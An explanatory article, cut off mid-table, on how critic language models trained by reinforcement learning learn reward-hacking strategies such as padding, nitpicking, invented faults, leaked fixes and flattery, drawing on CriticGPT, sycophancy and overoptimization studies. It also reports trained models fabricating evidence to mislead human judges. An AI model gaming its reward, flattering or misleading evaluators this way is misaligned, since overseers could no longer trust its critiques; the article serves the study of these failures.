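# How AI critics learn to earn reward without writing good critiques

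## How critics are trained and what counts as a degenerate strategy

A critic is a language model that reads a question and an answer and writes a critique of the answer. The critique makes one or more claims about faults in the answer and sometimes adds an overall verdict. The answer usually comes from another language model, the actor, which may revise it after reading the critique. Many developers train critics by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure gives each critique a numerical reward and training makes highly rewarded kinds of critique more likely. The reward should track how accurate and useful a critique is. If it tracks something slightly different, a critic can learn degenerate strategies, which are ways of writing that raise the reward without making the critiques more accurate or useful.

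### Why people train critics

People who check long or expert answers miss a lot. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked labelers to find flaws in short summaries, and those who could read a model's critiques found about 50% more. Code is harder to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to plant bugs in ChatGPT-written programs, then had contractors from the same pool review them. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each program, but they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than OpenAI's trained critic, CriticGPT, and fewer than an ordinary ChatGPT model prompted to criticize the code. The contractors wrote shorter reviews than the models, and some didn't know the software library involved.

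The same team ran its critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic named a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of those cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate replication without critiques, second annotators gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

Experts do not do much better at checking an AI's assessments. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors, while wrongly rejecting 10% of the correct outputs. Volume makes checking harder still, and *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes AI systems producing more code than people can review thoroughly. Mathematics now has a similar problem. OpenAI withdrew three preprints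 for errors less than 24 hours after posting them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

An untrained model, especially a small one, can't readily replace a trained critic. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares small open models with the strongest models as proof checkers. The small models' rate of missed errors was 13.3 percentage points higher on average, although their false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. The small models sometimes repeated a flawed step and approved it, or supplied a sound argument of their own without mentioning that the proof lacked one. Yet with twelve prompts taken together, one open model found all but 3 of 140 errors, so it already had at least some of the ability to detect them.

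Identifying an error is also a separate skill from sensing that one exists. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of solutions to difficult mathematics problems, one small model did extremely well at labeling steps and whole solutions as right or wrong but struggled to identify the error. Omissions are even harder for both people and models to identify. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) attributes this to there being nothing on the page to point at.

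### One training step

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns True when a file lies inside the directory `/safedir` and False otherwise. That request is the question, *x*. The actor's answer, *y*, is this:

```python
import os
def is_allowed(path):
    full = os.path.realpath(path)
    return full.startswith("/safedir")
```

The example simplifies one that McAleese and colleagues use. The third line finds the file's full location, following any links in the file system. The bug is in the last line, which compares characters without checking where a directory's name ends. The path `/safedir_old/keys.txt` begins with `/safedir`, so the function returns True for a file in a different directory.

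In a training step, the critic reads *x* and *y* and writes a critique, *c*, often producing several for the same pair. In some set-ups, the actor then reads *c* and writes a revised answer, *y′*. A scoring procedure turns these texts into a reward, *r*. Since 2022, developers have tried basing *r* on human ratings, the success of the revision, the correctness of the verdict, outside confirmation of each objection, agreement with human critiques, or a judge's decision. Finally, the training algorithm uses *r* to update the policy, which is the critic's probabilities of writing one text or another. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of such methods, describes the two algorithms that recur in this field, PPO and GRPO. PPO limits how far the policy can move in each update. GRPO compares each text's reward with the average for several texts on the same prompt.

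Under GRPO, if four critiques of the function earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, and the update makes the first critique more probable and the other three less so. The calculation does not distinguish what earned the reward from what merely accompanied it. If the winning critique named the bug and also opened with a compliment to the reader, both habits become a little more likely. Over thousands of steps, the effect on the compliment habit should average out, unless the scoring procedure itself rewards compliments.

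Two further components appear in many of these set-ups. A reward model is a network that learns from people's comparisons to predict which text they would prefer, so that it can score texts nobody has read. A KL penalty subtracts from the reward an amount that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The critic then trains to raise the average of

*r* − β · KL(π, π₀),

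where π is the current policy, π₀ the starting one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

### Precision, recall and the price of a false alarm

A good critique of the function might read: "The last line compares text, not directories. `/safedir_old/keys.txt` starts with `/safedir`, so the function returns True for a file outside the directory. Verdict: incorrect." This critique identifies the faulty line, explains the error and gives an input that anyone can test.

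Precision (*p*) is the share of a critique's claims that are right, and recall (*r*) is the share of the real errors that it reports. The good critique scores 1 on both. To count claims in longer texts, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, split each critique into the smallest statements that make sense alone. They measure precision as the proportion of those statements that are factual. For recall, they split a reference critique in the same way and measure how many of its statements the tested critique covers. They combine the two as F1 = 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*), which is high only when both precision and recall are high. GPT-4 wrote their reference critiques, and reporting a real error that the reference misses does not raise a critic's recall.

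*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same two ratios and sets precision to zero when a critique makes no claims. A rule like that would penalize a critic for correctly finding no errors in a flawless answer.

Raising one of these two measures tends to lower the other. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques that make more claims are more likely to catch a given bug, but that longer critiques also contain more nitpicks (true but unimportant complaints) and more invented faults. Nitpicks do not lower precision as defined above. For instance, "The function has no docstring" is true of the example, so adding it leaves precision at 1.

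Trębacz and colleagues put the cost of such comments into a formula for deciding which findings a code reviewer should show. The value of a finding is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

If catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a claim takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes ten more, then a claim is worth making once it has about a 21% chance of being right. A docstring complaint that saves one minute wastes four overall, even if it is certainly true, because checking it takes five. The right balance between catching bugs and avoiding false alarms therefore depends on the use. The same team accepts over-sensitive checks during training, where no person has to read every alarm, but asks for high precision in a reviewer that engineers use.

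### What the strategies look like

All the critiques below respond to the same function, and none of them explains the bug.

| Strategy | Specimen | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | "Path handling is a sensitive area, and code of this kind deserves thorough testing." | It fits any function that handles paths. |
| Hedging | "The last line may behave unexpectedly for some inputs, though it could also be fine." | No result could prove it wrong. |
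| Flagging everything | "The import, the function's first line, the `realpath` call and the return line all contain errors." | It hits the bug by covering every line. |
| Leaking the fix | "Change the last line to `return full.startswith("/safedir/")`." | The actor can copy it with no fault explained. |
| Flattery | "As a reviewer of your experience will have noticed, this is elegant code with one small wrinkle." | It works on the reader and names nothing. |

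If each flagged line counts as one claim, the critique that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/4, for an F1 of 0.4. Under a reward based on recall alone, it would score as high as the good critique. Padding and hedging are easier to prevent when the scoring rules cover them. For example, the rating guide in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) generally gives zero to a critique whose only point is that a position does not justify its claims. The leaked fix is harder to judge, because the extra slash does repair the function and a programmer might find it useful. It becomes a problem when developers treat a successful revision as proof that the critic can explain faults, because copying a line would produce the same success.

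### Reward hacking and over-optimization

These strategies are instances of reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the term for cases where optimizing an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, a proxy, leads to poor performance by the true reward. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

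*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′),

where *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the average totals the policies earn under each function. Put simply, the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy pays only for the attic, cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) beats cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true value 2), so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the proxy pays for the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower in true value, even though the proxy still ignores the kitchen. So leaving something out does not always do harm. But Skalse and colleagues also prove that once every policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them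 is constant, which makes it useless for training. The theorem shows that some change of policy would raise the proxy while lowering true value, but whether training will find that change is an empirical question.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how it happens. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human raters, trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, and then optimized a language model against the proxies. The gold score first rose and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted the curve

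*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to each set-up (this β has nothing to do with the penalty's strength). Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and training past that point makes the model worse. A KL penalty did not raise the peak. It acted like stopping early on the same curve, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

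Recent work finds the same pattern when a language model does the scoring. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, with an AI judge scoring each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family also graded the model on questions outside the training set. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers kept rising to 72%.

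More preference data helps, but with diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises that gain by about 40%. Their experiments involved picking or reweighting finished answers and did not include reinforcement learning.

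All three experiments optimized models that answer questions. Critics go through the same training loop, so there is good reason to expect the same curve from them, but we would have to measure a given critic to know whether it has passed its peak.

### When a bad critique is just a mistake

Suppose a critic writes of the example, "`realpath` raises an error if the file does not exist, so the function crashes on new paths." The claim is false for the code as written, but it would be true with Python's optional strict setting, and a human reviewer could easily confuse the two. We can't tell from one such critique what the critic learned from its reward.

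Critics trained without a reward also invent faults. Saunders and colleagues trained their model to imitate human-written critiques and required it to produce one even when the answer was perfect, so it could do little but nitpick or invent a fault. McAleese and colleagues found that prompted ChatGPT hallucinated bugs more often than CriticGPT did, so the specialised training reduced the problem there, although CriticGPT's rate was still well above that of human reviewers.

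Calling a behaviour degenerate requires evidence about training, which can be of two kinds. The first is that the trained critic shows more of the behaviour than the starting model does on the same questions. This evidence needs to be paired with a check on quality, because a critic that learns to make more claims may invent more faults and still find more real ones. The second is that reward rises while an independent measure falls, such as the share of planted errors the critic finds at a fixed rate of false alarms. Yang and colleagues explain that this divergence is informative because a judge with a fixed bias shifts its whole curve up or down, and cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. They concede that a judge whose errors change along with the policy could still mislead, so they also examined which criteria the training judge was crediting wrongly.

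Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, require both signs at once. They added a known bias to an AI judge, giving a bonus for a chosen shortcut such as self-praise or particular words. They dated the start of hacking to the step where the gap between the biased and unbiased scores and the share of high-scoring outputs that used the shortcut had both crossed a threshold. Hacking appeared in six of their eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478, so a model will not always find a flaw in the reward within a given run.

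Shortcuts that tended to occur in good answers early in training took hold sooner. Length looks like such a shortcut for critics, since longer critiques do catch more bugs, so padding should be among the first strategies to appear. If a critic invents a fault as often before training as after it, the error comes from a limit in the model's ability.

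## Critics scored by human raters, 2022 to 2024: padding, nitpicks and flattery

The most direct way to score a critique is to ask a person how good it is. OpenAI collected such ratings for two critics. The first, in 2022, learned by imitating critiques written by people, and OpenAI did not use the ratings as a reward. The second, CriticGPT in 2024, was trained on ratings by reinforcement learning.

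### Helpfulness labels without reinforcement learning

Saunders and colleagues studied short summaries that answered a question about one aspect of a text. Contractors wrote critiques that each described one flaw in a model's summary, and graded each flaw from minor to critical. The researchers trained a model to imitate roughly 15,000 of these critiques, then showed contractors 8 to 16 of the model's own critiques for each summary and asked whether each one was helpful. They added about 42,000 of these yes-or-no labels to the training data, so the same model also learned to estimate the probability that a person would call a critique helpful.

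The team used this probability, the helpfulness score, to sort critiques and pick the best of several. This selection is a mild form of optimization, but the model learned only by imitation. Saunders and colleagues note that such a model is unlikely to write a critique that no contractor would have written.

The critiques helped people find flaws. In the main experiment, labelers given critiques saw up to eight beside each summary, sorted by score, and could adopt any of them with a click. Contractors had written some of the summaries and deliberately hidden a flaw in each. Labelers with critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for labelers without. They were not simply adopting whatever the model offered. When the contractors checked the labelers' other complaints, they accepted 71% of those made with help and 73% of those made without.

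The extra complaints were mostly minor, though. On summaries written by the model, unassisted labelers found something to criticize in 54% of cases and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while assisted labelers found something in 78% and gave an average of 4.9. Some of that drop must reflect real flaws that people had missed, but some may come from showing a reader eight complaints, one of which will usually seem fair. Saunders and colleagues concede that some of the critiques were "fairly unimportant or nit-picky", and that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

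The team made the model criticize every answer, so the random samples include critiques of answers with little wrong with them. One answer correctly listed three ways to accompany Bach's motets. The model wrote that the answer should define "a cappella", that it was not a complete sentence, and that it "could be clearer in its pronoun use". A person marked all three critiques unhelpful, and the model scored the last at only 0.03. Another answer described Noël Oakeshott's family and mentioned that she had four children. Four of the eight critiques were only requests for the children's names. The model scored each of these at about 0.94, and each had the human label "helpful".

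The labels therefore filtered out empty complaints but not requests for one more detail. Any summary leaves something out, so a critic can always make such a request truthfully. A former colleague of the OpenAI team described the same habit in an Alignment Forum commentary, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*. The commentary quotes a randomly drawn critique, a request to add the winner's name to a summary about a cricket tournament. The commentator thought this critique was typical and was unsure how much extra length such details were worth.

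If the team had used the helpfulness score as a reward, nitpicks of this kind would have been an easy way to raise it. Two results hint at this. Using the best critique's score to tell honest summaries from misleading ones worked less well than asking the model whether a summary had flaws. The team suggests that the score may favour nitpicks over severe problems. They also tried choosing among several summaries by how helpful and severe a critique each one drew. Choosing from four beat choosing from two, but choosing from eight was possibly worse than choosing from four. The measurements were noisy, so this is weak evidence of over-optimization.

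### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to code and made the ratings more demanding. For most of the training data, a contractor planted a subtle bug in a program written by ChatGPT, then described the bug as if they had caught it in code review. The contractor also ran an existing critic on the program to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The team did not enforce this rule strictly, but the rule made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

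The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. The form had six questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Question on the form | Strategy it should discourage |
|---|---|
| Does the critique point out the planted bug? | Vague or pleasant remarks that miss it |
| Does it miss any clear and severe problem? | Stopping after one finding |
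| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | Padding with trivial complaints |
| Does it contain at least one fake problem? | Inventing faults |
| How concise is it? | Wordiness |
| How good is it overall, relative to the others? | None in particular |

The team trained the reward model on only the last answer, so it learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings. The other five answers could affect the reward only by influencing the contractor's general opinion. Written instructions also asked contractors to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques without nitpicks. The team then used PPO to train the critic against the reward model, starting from the same checkpoint as the ChatGPT models in the study.

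The planted bugs made critiques easier to rate. Without a known bug, a contractor may be unable to check an obscure claim, may miss what a critique left out, and may end up judging style. McAleese and colleagues found that two contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the program was an ordinary low-rated answer, but agreed much more when it had a planted bug with a description attached. Critics trained without planted bugs performed far worse in the team's automated tests, probably because the noisier comparisons produced a worse reward model.

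### What the raters preferred

In OpenAI's paper, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. Both comparisons used the same set of naturally occurring bugs that earlier reviewers had caught. The paper's abstract reports the first result as 63%, while OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* (2024), reports the second as 63%. The announcement attributes the preference over ChatGPT partly to fewer nitpicks and invented problems.

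Raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. Those bugs resembled the training data and were harder for people to spot, so the lower figure is a better guide to ordinary use.

Critiques that people prefer do not necessarily help them judge the answer better. McAleese and colleagues tested this with an early critic on difficult competition programming problems. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had twenty minutes to pick the one that passed and could not run the code. The critiques did not help significantly. The researchers suspect the test was unfair to the critic, because they had sampled many solutions to find pairs that would fool people but had not given the critic comparable computation.

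The result on "flawless" ChatGPT answers is more encouraging. Reviewers marked down 24% with a critique and 6% without. But the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had named a problem, so it partly reflects the critic's skill at choosing which answers to question. It also reflects whatever influence the critique had on the reviewer. There was no planted bug to settle who was right, so a persuasive false alarm would raise the 24% just as a real discovery would. OpenAI's web page acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing invented problems.

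Most of those answers contained no code, although CriticGPT had trained on code. The reward model was useful there too, because the team found more real problems and fewer invented ones when they looked first at the answers whose critiques it scored highly.

### Why longer critiques tempt a critic

Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more nitpicks and invented faults. Similarly, McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones.

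A longer critique is more likely to catch the bug and more likely to include a spurious claim, even if the critic's skill doesn't change. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each claim has a 15% chance of identifying the bug and a 30% chance of being spurious, and that claims are independent. With *n* claims, the chance of catching the bug is 1 − 0.85ⁿ, and the chance that the critique has no spurious claims is 0.7ⁿ.

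| Claims | Chance of catching the bug | Chance of no spurious claim |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48% | 24% |
| 10 | 80% | 3% |
| 20 | 96% | under 0.1% |

Going from four claims to ten makes the critic look much better at finding bugs, although each claim is only as good as before. The reader of the longer critique has to check an average of three spurious claims instead of 1.2.

Whether a longer critique earns more reward depends on how raters weigh catching the bug against making spurious claims. Suppose a rater gives credit for catching the bug and subtracts a fixed penalty if the critique contains any spurious claim. Going from four claims to ten then raises the expected reward unless the penalty is more than about 1.5 times the credit. Going from ten to twenty raises it unless the penalty is nearly six times the credit, because almost every ten-claim critique already contains a spurious claim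 and so already incurs the penalty. The questions about nitpicks and fake problems on CriticGPT's form have this weakness because raters record only whether there is at least one.

Penalizing every spurious claim works better. If the penalty is a tenth of the reward for catching a bug, the total reward peaks at ten claims, and if it is a quarter, the total peaks at five. Real claims are not independent, and a critic that raises its strongest points first will gain less from the tenth claim than this model suggests. But a rater who mostly notices whether a critique mentions the bug will still encourage padding.

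### Reinforcement learning made the critic more cautious

Contrary to what that argument would predict, CriticGPT was more conservative than ChatGPT when trained by reinforcement learning alone, before the team added any search procedure. It made fewer claims, and a larger share of them were right. Its recall on bugs that earlier reviewers had caught was sometimes lower than ChatGPT's.

McAleese and colleagues attribute the lower recall to CriticGPT's conservatism and to the production ChatGPT having received considerably more training. To separate these effects, they trained a version of ChatGPT with a budget closer to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than this version on the same kind of bug. Training on the critique ratings therefore improved the critic overall, and at least some of its apparent loss of recall came from the unequal comparison.

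The rating task plausibly explains the caution. A contractor who knows about one planted bug can easily reward a critique that names only that bug. A second, real bug that wasn't planted is harder to confirm, and the contractor may take it for a nitpick or an invention, so each further claim brings more risk than credit. The team did not test this explanation, but it fits the instructions, which favoured concise critiques and discouraged nitpicks.

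Some padding survived. All three examples of CriticGPT's work in the paper end with a sentence urging that the issues be fixed, which would fit any list of complaints. In one of them, the critic correctly finds the `/safedir` bug but also objects that opening a file for reading ignores people who might want to write to it. The authors say the critic overstates the severity of the other issues in that program, and that at least one comment in another example describes an invented bug. The paper prints no ChatGPT critiques of the same programs, so we can't tell from these examples whether training added these habits or failed to remove them.

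### Force Sampling Beam Search

The trained critic wrote short critiques, so the team used Force Sampling Beam Search to make it search more thoroughly when a user wanted more coverage. The method runs when the critic is in use and does not change its training. It relies on the critiques' format, in which each comment follows a quoted piece of the answer, called a highlight.

1. The procedure inserts the symbols that open a highlight, which forces the critic to choose some part of the answer and comment on it. It samples four critiques that begin this way.
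2. The reward model scores the four, and the procedure keeps the best two.
3. It removes the end marker from each of the two, along with any final paragraph that has no highlight. It then opens a new highlight, so that the critic has to add another comment, and samples four continuations of each.
4. It repeats the selection and extension until there have been four rounds. The first round yields four critiques and the other three yield eight each, for a total of 28.
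5. From all 28, it returns the critique with the highest value of

reward score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × number of highlights.

The paper calls the second term a length penalty, but as written, a positive modifier adds to the score for each highlighted passage. Suppose the search produces three critiques with two, four and six highlights, and the reward model scores them 1.5, 1.2 and 0.4. With a modifier of zero, the critique with two highlights wins. At 0.2, the totals are 1.9, 2.0 and 1.6, so the one with four wins. At 0.5, they are 2.5, 3.2 and 3.4, so the one with six wins.

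In effect, the developers reward length explicitly and can choose how strongly. This is not simply an incentive to pad, because a long critique wins only if its reward score has not fallen too far. The team tried four settings, which gave averages of two, three, four and five highlights for the trained critic. The paper's CriticGPT results generally use the setting with four. Higher settings produced more comprehensive critiques with more spurious claims, as expected from the arithmetic above.

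The same search also made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but they never became as precise as the trained critic's, so both the training and the search were useful. Forcing the critic to add another comment has the same drawback as forcing it to critique a perfect answer. Once there are no real problems left, it still has to produce a comment, and only the reward model can filter that comment out before it reaches the reader.

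People can do some of this filtering. In another experiment, contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, often deleting comments. The edited critiques contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's alone, and balanced coverage against false alarms better than any setting of the search. McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance would be best for people who rate answers for a living. Finding out would require collecting data and training separately for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

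### Flattery

A critic can also raise its ratings by pleasing the rater or the author of the answer. These are the same person when someone asks an assistant for feedback on their own work.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants for sycophancy, which they define as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. They asked each assistant to comment on a mathematical solution, an argument or a poem, then asked again after adding a sentence such as "I wrote the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". GPT-4 judged whether the second comment was more positive than the first. The assistants regularly praised the same text more when the user claimed to have written or liked it, and less when the user claimed to dislike it.

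The study also tracked one assistant, Claude 2, through reinforcement learning. Its sycophancy in feedback increased during training, though some was present at the start. Training used a preference model, a reward model built partly from human comparisons, which sometimes rewarded flattering falsehoods. When a user stated a misconception, a well-written answer that agreed scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time.

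Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on ratings will strengthen such a habit. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used for CriticGPT. Let *p* be the share of the starting model's outputs that show the habit, and let *r*₁ and *r*₀ be the average rewards of outputs with and without it. With a strong KL penalty β, the change in how often the habit appears is approximately

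*p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / β.

If a critic flatters in 20% of its critiques, flattery adds 0.5 to the reward and β is 2, the share of critiques with flattery rises to about 24%. If the share starts at 2%, it rises to only about 2.5%. The same formula applies to nitpicks, padding and any other habit. With weaker penalties, a few outputs with very high rewards can matter more than the averages. The paper attributes the reward gap to raters' own biases, which the reward model learns from their comparisons.

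The formula allows sycophancy to decrease as well as increase, and recent measurements show both. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training on three measures of sycophancy. Training on preferences increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of it was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model imitates example answers. One of the measures was ELEPHANT, a 2025 benchmark that scores whether advice validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts their assumptions, and the finished models gave sycophantic responses on it 74% to 87% of the time. None of the three measures tests critiques of a text, and the preference stage used methods other than PPO. But the study suggests that a critic built from an ordinary assistant may already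 be prone to flattery before its developer collects any ratings.

How much modern assistants flatter depends heavily on the subject. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) counts praise as excessive when it exceeds what the user's contribution deserves, given its quality and the user's expected ability. Praise that suits a child who solves a simple sum may be excessive for an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 12.0% of responses and GPT-5.4 in 15.1%, while the rates for two other models were around 30%. Claude's rate was 41.9% on moral reasoning but only 0.3% on chemistry questions. Models seem to have less room to flatter when an answer is plainly right or wrong, so flattery may be a bigger problem for critics of essays and arguments than for critics of code and mathematics.

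Critiques have real consequences in scientific reviewing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) examined the AI-generated reviews at a recent leading AI conference, which made up 21% of the total. These reviews gave scores one point higher on average than the other reviews and put less weight on the clarity and significance of the research. The higher scores might be flattery, but they could equally come from failing to notice weaknesses.

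These measurements all concern general assistants or reviews by unspecified models, not critics trained by reinforcement learning. CriticGPT is the obvious critic to check, but its rating form had no question about flattery, and McAleese and colleagues report no measurement of it. It is still unknown whether human ratings teach a dedicated critic to flatter.

### What blind rating and known bugs can prevent

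McAleese and colleagues hid the source of each critique from the rater, which keeps people from favouring a critique because a person wrote it or because it came from the newer model. It can't hide a confident tone or a compliment, which are part of the text. The blinding also failed for one of the four critiques during training, because the contractor rating it had written it and could easily recognize it. Contractors tended to rate their own critiques higher than independent raters did. For the evaluations, the team made sure nobody rated their own work.

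Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) show in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that blinding does little against persuasive text. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge the results without knowing which came from the trained models. The judges had three minutes for a passage and ten for a program, and earned more for correct decisions. They approved more of the trained models' answers, but those answers were hardly more often correct. Training raised the chance that a judge accepted a wrong answer by 24.1 percentage points on the passages, under one of two reward models, and by 18.3 points on the programs.

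These models wrote answers, not critiques, but the passage task was close to criticism because the model had to argue that its choice was right. After training, it selected or fabricated supporting evidence and built arguments that were consistent but untrue. A critic could defend an invented fault in the same way. The programming reward shows how this can happen without any intent to deceive. The team had noticed that people usually checked programs with a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest ones. The trained model wrote programs that were less readable and often passed the judges' own tests despite being wrong.

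Hiding information from the critic may help more against flattery of authors. The assistants in Sharma and colleagues' experiment could adjust their feedback only because the prompt revealed what the user had written or liked. A critic that sees only the question and the answer has no such cue. Using a rater who is not the author and has no stake in the answer also helps, but only partly. Sharma and colleagues' raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves, yet they sometimes preferred the answers that endorsed them.

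When raters know about a planted bug, they can check whether a critique identifies it, regardless of the critique's tone. A critique that compliments the code and misses the bug fails the first question on the form. Contractors agreed with one another more on that question than on whether a critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. But every other claim in the critique still depends on the rater's judgment, so padding and persuasion can still earn reward there. When most answers in the training set contain a bug, the critic also has little reason to approve a correct one.

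Planting bugs also shaped what the critic looked for. McAleese and colleagues found that the critic trained by reinforcement learning alone did relatively better on planted bugs than on natural ones, and that it had learned to leave out many kinds of error that contractors rarely planted. A developer who measured it only on planted bugs would not have noticed that loss.

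## Critics scored by the corrected answer, 2023 to early 2025: handing over the solution

Human ratings are expensive, and raters can reward only what they are able to check. From 2023, several teams scored critics by results instead. The actor reads the critique and revises its answer, and the critic's reward depends on how good the revision is:

r_refine = r_oracle(x, y′).

r_oracle is any procedure that grades an answer without reading the critique, such as running tests on a program or comparing a result with a known solution. Compliments and padding now earn nothing unless they help the actor improve its answer. But a critic can also raise this reward by solving the problem itself and putting the solution in the critique. Researchers call this answer leakage.

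### RL4F and Retroformer

*RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) trained a small critic to help GPT-3, a model more than 200 times larger, without changing GPT-3 itself. For summaries and everyday action plans, the critic's reward measured how much wording GPT-3's revision shared with a reference text. For word sorting, it measured how close the revised list was to the correct one.

GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly at first. Critiques from a critic trained only by imitation cut this to 38.9%, while critiques from the critic trained with reinforcement learning raised it to 66.1%. But the fixed instruction "Improve the answer" did almost as well, at 65.9%, so the content of the critiques seems to have mattered little on that task.

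The team judged critiques only by the revised answers, because different critiques can lead to the same correct answer. When they read the critiques of summaries, they often found repetition and generic complaints, such as "it is wrong and should be fixed". One critique was more specific and told GPT-3 to mention that a character was not sure how to ask a classmate on a date. GPT-3 added that sentence almost word for word but left in the false sentence before it.

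*Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to write reflections on an agent's failed attempts. The reward was the agent's score on the next attempt minus its score on the failed one. With GPT-3 as the agent and four retries, success on a question-answering task was 54%, compared with 50% when an untrained model wrote the reflections. On simulated household tasks, success rose from 84% to 100%.

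One of their examples shows that this reward does not require an accurate diagnosis. The agent had to name a spin-off of the television series *Teen Titans*, and it failed because it also named the original series. The trained model wrote in its reflection that the agent had failed because it found a video game instead of the spin-off. Yao and colleagues present this as better analysis of the failure, and it does direct the agent back to the right search results, but it is wrong about why the agent failed.

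### CTRL

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, February 2025) was the fullest early test of this reward. It introduced CTRL, a method for training critics of code, using 18,820 programming problems with unit tests, which run a program on set inputs and check its outputs. A revision earned 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The actor and the critic both started as the open model Qwen2.5-Coder, with 32 billion parameters, and training changed only the critic.

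The team trained the model in two stages, the second of which was reinforcement learning. In the first, the team ran the actor's programs and gave the results to the model as hints. For a partly correct program, the hint included a failed test with its expected and actual outputs. The model wrote critiques using these hints, and the team then trained it to produce the same critiques without them. This taught it the format, which was an analysis, suggestions, and a verdict of correct or incorrect.

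The team first tried PPO, which relies on a second network, the value network, to predict the reward while the critic is still writing. PPO uses these predictions to work out which parts of the text deserve credit, but they were unstable. Xie and colleagues explain that a critique's quality depends on several things at once, so the network could not learn which parts had earned the reward. The reward was also noisy because it depended on both a sampled critique and a sampled revision.

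GRPO does without the value network. For each program, the team sampled eight critiques, had the actor revise once after each, and gave critique *i* the advantage

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − μ) / σ,

where *R*ᵢ is the reward for its revision, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that program.

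The table gives results on CodeContests, a benchmark of hard competition problems. Qwen2.5-Coder is the actor and revises each answer once. The last two columns are shares of all answers.

| Critic | Correct after revision | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, first stage only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
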